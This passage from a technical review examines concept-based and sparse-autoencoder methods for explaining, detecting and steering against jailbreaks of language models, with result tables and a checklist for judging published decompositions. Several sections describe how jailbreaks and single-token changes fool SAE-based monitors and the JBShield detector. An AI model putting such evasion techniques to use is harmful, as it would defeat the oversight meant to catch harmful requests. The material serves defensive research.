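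*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that accept images as well as text. The paper builds a dictionary of more than 15,000 concepts from captioned images and first uses it in the same way as PaCE. It then introduces DACO, which initializes an SAE with the concept vectors and adjusts them during training.

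DACO sorts the trained SAE entries by their similarity to the average of the most undesirable concepts and to the average of the most desirable ones. When the model runs, DACO removes the undesirable entries' contributions and adds a fixed amount of each desirable entry. The researchers compared these methods on JailBreakV-28K, a set of jailbreaks with images, and on MMMU, a set of exam questions about images. An automatic judge scored safety from 0 to 1.

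| Method | Qwen2.5-VL safety | Qwen2.5-VL MMMU | LLaVA 1.6 safety | LLaVA 1.6 MMMU | InternVL3.5 safety | InternVL3.5 MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.543 | 54.6% | 0.203 | 34.6% | 0.649 | 66.3% |
| Safety prompt | 0.622 | 51.6% | 0.310 | 32.8% | 0.755 | 62.9% |
| Vector addition | 0.675 | 44.1% | 0.559 | 29.2% | 0.847 | 53.2% |
| PaCE's method | 0.752 | 49.6% | 0.690 | 32.6% | 0.926 | 59.5% |
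| DACO | 0.841 | 52.1% | 0.803 | 33.1% | 0.970 | 62.0% |

In all three models, DACO gave the safest answers and PaCE's method came second. Both preserved more exam accuracy than vector addition. These results support using a decomposition to set the size of an edit, although DACO also adds desirable concepts in fixed amounts.

Luo and colleagues also used a harder set of harmless prompts, with requests and images that contain alarming details. The undefended model refused 9% of them, compared with 11% for DACO, 12% for PaCE's method, 18% for vector addition and 22% for the safety prompt. DACO's safety gains therefore don't come mainly from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

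The named concepts account for only part of DACO's success. When the researchers trained the same kind of SAE without starting from the concept vectors, safety fell only from 0.841 to 0.822 and exam accuracy from 52.1% to 50.5%. The concept vectors helped more with an older kind of SAE, raising safety from 0.736 to 0.808.

### Unfamiliar attacks and simpler defences

Assogba and colleagues tested whether an edit based on some kinds of jailbreak would also stop others. They started with five attacks that add text around a harmful request without changing its wording. This let them compare the SAE's weights on the same words with and without the jailbreak. They used a statistical test to find entries that changed consistently, ranked those entries, and subtracted the average change for the top ones.

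The edit amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations, because the selected entries and amounts are the same for every prompt. The SAE determines what goes into that vector, whereas an ordinary difference of means also includes everything else the jailbreak text changed, such as tone and format.

The researchers tested the edit on seven attacks they had not used to choose the entries, six of which reword or disguise the request. In all four models, the edit still gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on these attacks than the ordinary difference of means. This is stronger evidence than a test on new prompts for a familiar attack, and it suggests that the five original attacks share something with attacks that look quite different.

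Comparisons with simpler defences are less favourable. The next table shows safety over all twelve attacks, where 100 means every answer was harmless. For the two kinds of steering, it shows the best result achieved without losing more than 10 points on MMLU, instruction following or fluency. The reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, placed before the prompt. The filter is OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks the prompt separately.

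| Model | No defence | Reminder | Difference of means | SAE steering | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

Under this limit, the filter beat SAE steering in every model. In Llama, a simple reminder also beat steering, with almost no loss of usefulness. The comparison may make the filter look better than it is, because Assogba and colleagues took its usefulness scores from the undefended model and so didn't count any harmless prompts the filter would have blocked.

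SAE steering can achieve higher safety than the filter. With no limit on side effects, it reached about 99% safety in every model, but fluency fell to between 0% and 20%. Safety at that level mostly means that the model no longer writes usable text, so a safety score needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness.

The researchers also tested PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. When usefulness could fall by at most 10 points, SAE steering reached 25–36% safety, compared with 18–24% for the difference of means and 36–39% for the filter. With a 25-point limit, SAE steering reached 63–68% in three models but only 34% in Gemma 2 9B. It therefore outperformed the filter against PAIR only in those three models, and only when the researchers accepted a considerable loss of usefulness.

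### Does success confirm the labels?

A successful edit shows that a direction affects behaviour, but not that the direction has the right name, because editing one concept also changes others that overlap with it. In the two-number example, pretence and deception have a cosine of 0.96, so adding 1 unit of pretence moves the activation 0.96 units along the deception direction. If a model responded only to deception, steering with pretence would work almost as well as steering with deception, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that pretence was the cause.

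The same problem applies to the safety concepts in Feature Stories. Adding a vector labelled "refusing bioweapon assistance" might stop an attack that asks for help with fraud, because the vector contains a general tendency to refuse. Researchers could test the specific label by checking whether the vector reduces harm more for bioweapon requests than for others. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the results over five concepts and all requests, so their test can't show whether it does. Their earlier steering experiments with neutral prompts are better evidence for the labels, because a judge checked whether the answers expressed the named concept.

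DACO depends even less on precise labels. It only has to sort SAE entries by whether they are closer to the desirable or the undesirable concepts, so its results support that broad division but not the label of any one entry.

Assogba and colleagues chose entries without using their labels, then looked at the labels of the top 25 for Llama. The first was about legal limits on free speech, which seems related to refusing requests, but others were about web links, music artists, healthy drinks and Java programming. They say that explaining the model's behaviour through individual entries remains quite challenging, even though steering with these entries works.

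All 25 entries were weaker in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and only six were active in any of the jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features of the original request rather than introducing new ones. But the entries ranked third to twelfth all had average values between 10.7 and 11.0 on the plain requests. This similarity could mean that they respond to one shared property, such as the request's position at the start of the user's text, rather than to ten separate concepts.

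Labels matter more when people need to understand why a system blocked a prompt. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built *LLMSymGuard*, since renamed ConceptGuard, which blocks prompts using explicit rules based on SAE entries in Llama 3.2 1B. They trained the SAE on first-layer activations from 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 entries, 473 were active often enough to study. They discarded 339 of these because they responded mainly to stock phrases, punctuation and similar text, which left 134 with meaningful content.

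The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of these entries are unusually strong on the same token. It blocked 78.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.2% for Llama Guard 3 1B, a separate safety classifier, and 21.6% for the model's own refusals. But it also blocked 21.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none and the model refused 1.6%. If 1 in 100 prompts were harmful, the rule would block about 27 harmless prompts for every harmful one it blocked. These results use the best settings found in a search, so the rule may do worse on new prompts.

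ConceptGuard tests whether the entries can detect harmful prompts, not whether they cause harmful answers, because it doesn't edit activations. The entries were also much less specific than the rules need. All 134 responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to the same one, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Aswal and Hudelot attribute this to their training data, in which that category covers many of the prompt labels. They had hoped to write separate rules for different kinds of harm, but left this for future work. With entries this broad, an operator would learn little about what was wrong with a prompt from seeing which entries triggered a block.

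## When does a decomposition give the wrong explanation?

Broad labels like ConceptGuard's make an explanation vague, but a decomposition with precise labels can still be wrong. The concept that mattered may be missing from the dictionary, or a concept may rank first by chance. Someone may have manipulated the readings, and some concepts may not be directions.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

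Scherbakov and colleagues chose every pair in Feature Stories for its relevance to alignment, so the decomposition will list changes in alignment concepts whatever a suffix does to a model's activations. The stories are also all coherent, so the dictionary has no entry for gibberish, the most obvious property of a GCG suffix.

Suppose a suffix's only effect is to add 5 units of "garbled text", a direction (0.6, 0.8) that isn't in the dictionary. The dictionary's only entry is "compliance", at (1, 0). The total change is (3, 4), so compliance gets a projection readout of 3, and that number alone doesn't reveal a problem. Reconstruction also gives compliance a weight of 3, but it leaves a remainder of (0, 4), which is 80% as long as the total change. A remainder that large is a warning that most of the change was something other than compliance.

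For GCG suffixes, Scherbakov and colleagues report only readouts, which don't show how much of the suffixes' effect their concepts cover. They could fit the concept vectors to the average change the suffixes cause and measure the remainder, but they would need a baseline, because any 1,036 independent directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions will reconstruct about a quarter of a random vector's squared length. Using only the 46 shared directions that account for 90% of the dictionary would be more informative, because 46 arbitrary directions would reconstruct only about 1%. If the 46 shared directions reconstructed 60% of the change, the dictionary would cover most of the suffixes' effect, whereas 5% would mean that the top-ten lists describe a minor part of it.

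A small remainder doesn't show that the labels are right, since a dictionary about something else might fit equally well. Researchers could test this by building 1,036 pairs about cooking, weather and furniture in the same way. If the largest shifts for these concepts were as large as those for the safety concepts, the suffixes probably changed something that affects both dictionaries, such as the text's coherence. Much smaller shifts would support the safety labels.

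Researchers could also shuffle the labels by randomly assigning each pair's stories to the two sides before subtracting the averages. The resulting vectors wouldn't represent the concept, but they would still reflect other differences between stories, such as topic and language. This makes them a stricter control than random directions, which mostly have little to do with how real activations vary. Scherbakov and colleagues shuffled the labels for their word-based classifier, and its AUROC fell to 0.48–0.50, about what guessing would give. They report no such test for the suffix shifts.

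Researchers could also shuffle the names of the finished vectors and ask people whether the new top-ten lists sound like the effects of a jailbreak. Many random lists might, because every name concerns alignment. Qwen's real list would probably still stand out, because all ten entries are about refusing or resisting, but Llama's might not, because its entries include guilt and inclusive design.

Scherbakov and colleagues deliberately chose a limited dictionary. They argue that researchers should identify the parts of a model's concept space that are useful for a particular safety question, rather than try to recover all of it. That is a good reason to use a limited dictionary when studying a known safety concept, but not when asking the open-ended question of what a suffix did.

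### The largest of many shifts

The GCG rankings use each concept's largest shift at any layer, so the search for Qwen covered 1,036 concepts at 36 layers, or about 37,000 values. If these values were independent, normally distributed noise, a typical one would be about 0.8 standard deviations from zero, but the largest would be about 4.3.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known example of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The network could not have learned anything about sentiment, yet some of its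 activation patterns correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

Noise of this kind can't explain the largest GCG shifts. Even if a suffix made the average activation perpendicular to what it was before, the largest shift along any of 37,000 random directions would be only about 0.1, compared with 0.202 for Qwen's top concept. But random directions are a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons* describes cases in which an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to the same analysis of a randomised network. For a GCG suffix, the 0.202 shift needs to be compared with the shifts that other suffixes produce.

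A null distribution would answer this by showing how large the top shift tends to be when there is no attack. Researchers could build one in three steps:

1. Add a random string, as long as the GCG suffix, to each of the 520 AdvBench requests.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, and record the largest shift of any concept.
3. Do this 99 times with new strings.

Recording only the largest shift corrects for the search, because the random strings have the same 37,000 chances to produce a large shift. The probability that a GCG shift exceeds all 99 values by chance is 1 in 100. If 95% of the values were below 0.14, all ten of Qwen's top shifts on AdvBench would pass, but only three of Llama's would, and those three would not include "inclusive design" or "guilt".

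The same steps would work with harmless sentences, which control for the effect of adding text, or with GCG suffixes optimised for harmless outputs, which also control for the effect of optimisation.

Another experiment with Feature Stories shows how selection can make a control look more convincing than it is. Scherbakov and colleagues gave the models messages from a user who had taken increasing doses of Tylenol, ibuprofen or cough syrup. For each model, they plotted the two concepts that responded most strongly to the dose, next to one random direction, which stayed near zero. The two most responsive of 1,036 concepts should respond more strongly than a single random direction even if none of the concepts is related to overdoses. A fairer control would be the two most responsive of 1,036 random directions.

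They also varied the number of steps a user had walked, to check that the concepts weren't just responding to bigger numbers. But they had selected the concepts partly for their weak response to step counts, so this control was likely to succeed. Testing the selected concepts on new prompts would avoid both problems.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer even more candidates to search. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries among them. The test used the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE entries in a very small language model, and asked which of them carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method gives each entry an artificial copy, with the same correlations to the other entries but no information of its own about the reviews. A classifier then uses both, and each entry gets a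 score:

W = |β| − |β̃|

β and β̃ are the classifier's weights for the entry and its copy. If an entry is useless, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of entries with W below −t estimates how many useless entries have W above t. Enkhbayar chose the lowest t at which this estimate, plus one for caution, was at most 10% of the number of entries with W above t, which left 129 entries.

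Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, and the classifier may rely on just one of several entries that carry the same information. The 10% limit also holds only on average, and only if the copies match how the entries behave. Enkhbayar modelled the entries with a normal distribution, although SAE entries are often exactly zero. With better copies, researchers could use the method to find which entries distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

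### Readings that one word can change

People can also deliberately change SAE readings. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much they could change a reading by replacing or adding a single token, chosen by an automated search. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with four sets of short texts that included harmful requests and film reviews, and measured what share of the most active entries stayed the same.

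In Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with a harmful request's original reading to roughly 20–30%. When the researchers tried to imitate the reading of an unrelated harmless text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with it. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual entries they targeted. They consistently failed in one setting, switching on the entries that were initially least active. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these entries are never active on any text.

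To see whether the model's own activations had changed as much, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one broad property in each set of texts, such as whether a request was harmful. After the one-token changes, the share of texts in which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in some cases it did not rise. The probes could therefore usually still detect the harm in a request from the activations, even though the SAE's list of concepts had changed.

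Li and colleagues conclude that their changes barely affected the model's activations, but the probe results aren't enough to show this. A probe for harm can keep working while much else in an activation changes, so some of the new SAE readings may be accurate. The search also targeted the SAE rather than the probes, which might be just as easy to fool if a search targeted them.

The results are still a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that checks for SAE entries about weapons could miss a harmful request that the model still represents as harmful. Li and colleagues say that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing to remove unreliable signals. However, they measured SAE readings but not compliance, so their experiment doesn't show that one prompt could both mislead the monitor and jailbreak the model.

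Ordinary rewording can also change the reading. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original reading fell to 66–73%, depending on the model and SAE, but none of the individual entries the researchers were tracking switched on or off. The overlap measure may exaggerate the instability because it counts an entry that barely makes the list as much as the strongest one.

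These results suggest checking an SAE explanation of a role-play jailbreak by rewording the prompt several times and keeping only the concepts that recur. This is harder with a GCG suffix, because changing even one token may stop the attack from working.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Li and colleagues manipulated general-purpose SAEs, but the same problem affects detectors designed for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues had reported that, in some settings, no attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded against JBShield, their detector based on a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept, even when the attacks took the detector into account.

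*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested JBShield against a stronger attack, optimised with knowledge of how the detector works. The attack got past the detector and produced harmful answers in 46.2% of cases on average, and 53.4% in the strongest setting. It succeeded in up to 30.7% of cases against the full system, which also tries to neutralise the jailbreaks it detects. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the problem.

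These attacks are also evidence against Zhang and colleagues' view that jailbroken models still recognise the harm. The new attacks worked while the toxic concept's score was below the detector's threshold. The score alone can't show whether the attacks hid the harm from the model or the concept vector stopped tracking harm on these prompts.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations point along the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a profile of 15 numbers. It then checks how unusual the profile is compared with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance d:

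d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the prompt's profile, μ is the average profile, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. Suppose the refusal scores at two layers usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt one standard deviation above average at both layers has a distance of 1.0. A prompt one standard deviation above average at the first layer and one below at the second has a distance of 4.5, although each score is just as close to its average. RTV can therefore catch an attack that makes the scores at different layers inconsistent.

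RTV, calibrated without any jailbreaks, distinguished the new attack from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Derya and Sunar then designed attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded in 7% of cases and needed 13 times as much computation. Testing against such attacks gives better evidence than testing against fixed ones, but the same two researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, and they tested only optimised suffixes. They also cite earlier work that bypassed other detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance.

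RTV explains less than JBShield was meant to. An alert from RTV means a prompt's refusal scores form an unusual pattern, but it doesn't identify the concepts that produced the pattern.

### Concepts that no direction captures

All of these methods assume that the relevant concepts are directions, but Kirch and colleagues found signs that some features of jailbreaks are non-linear. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that if harmful concepts are non-linear, no edit can remove all information about harm from the activations while keeping everything the model needs for harmless tasks.

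They start from a known result about edits of the form r(h) = Ph + b, where h is the activation, P is a table of numbers and b is a fixed vector. Such an edit removes all linear correlation with harm exactly when

P Cov(h, z) = 0

Here z is the harm label, and Cov(h, z) measures how each number in the activation varies with it. An activation can meet this condition and still contain non-linear information about harm. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 for harmless prompts, −1 for half of the harmful prompts and 1 for the other half. Its covariance with harm is zero, so it already meets the condition, but harm can still be read from its square, which is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one.

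For the general case, Yang and colleagues state a theorem about edits that make activations completely independent of harm. According to the theorem, the smallest such edit, measured by the average squared distance it moves the activations, replaces every activation with the same average vector. This also destroys all the useful information. The theorem assumes only that the activations have finite variance and contain some information about harm.

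As worded, the theorem is too strong. Suppose an activation is a single number that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Prompts at 0 and 1 are about cooking, prompts at 2 and 3 are about chemistry, and prompts at odd numbers are harmful. An edit could replace 0 and 1 with 0.5, and 2 and 3 with 2.5. The edited activation still shows the topic but contains no information about harm, and the average squared change is 0.25. Replacing every value with the average, 1.5, would give an average squared change of 1.25.

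The example does support a weaker version of the argument. A linear edit could remove the correlation with harm only by deleting the number, which would also remove the topic. The better edit is non-linear, and finding it requires knowing how harm and topic are arranged, which nobody knows for a real model. Yang and colleagues also report that jailbreaks often succeeded despite two existing editing methods, and that a curved boundary separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in a plot of the activations.

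Their proposed solution, COCA, changes the model instead of the edit. They fine-tune it to list any unsafe concepts in a request before deciding how to respond, which is meant to concentrate information about harm in a few directions. They report that jailbreaks, including kinds absent from training, became less successful on four models, and that the models stayed good at mathematics and coding. Their proof that the information becomes concentrated assumes a model with separate outputs for the concept and the reply, and they acknowledge that the models they trained don't have this structure. Fine-tuning also produces a different model, so a cleaner decomposition of it wouldn't explain why a jailbreak worked on the original.

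An explanation can be useful even if deleting its direction does not remove the whole concept. To see how much of a concept, such as harm, a direction captures, researchers can delete the direction and train a non-linear probe on what is left. If the probe still detects harm, the direction captured only part of the concept, although the model may not use the rest.

### What to ask of a published decomposition

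*The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state exactly what an explanation is meant to answer, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. For a decomposition of a jailbreak, readers can ask:

- **Comparison:** Which layer and token did the researchers read, and what did they compare the jailbreak with?
- **Coverage:** How much of the change do the named concepts reconstruct, and would an unrelated dictionary of the same size do as well?
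- **Selection:** How many concepts and layers did they search, and did the control go through the same search?
- **Stability:** Do the same concepts appear with another solver, another dictionary or a reworded prompt?
- **Effect:** On new attacks, does changing the concept matter more than an equally large change to an unrelated one?
- **Linearity:** Can a non-linear probe still find the concept after the researchers remove its direction?
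- **Security:** If the decomposition is part of a monitor, has anyone who knows how it works tried to defeat it?
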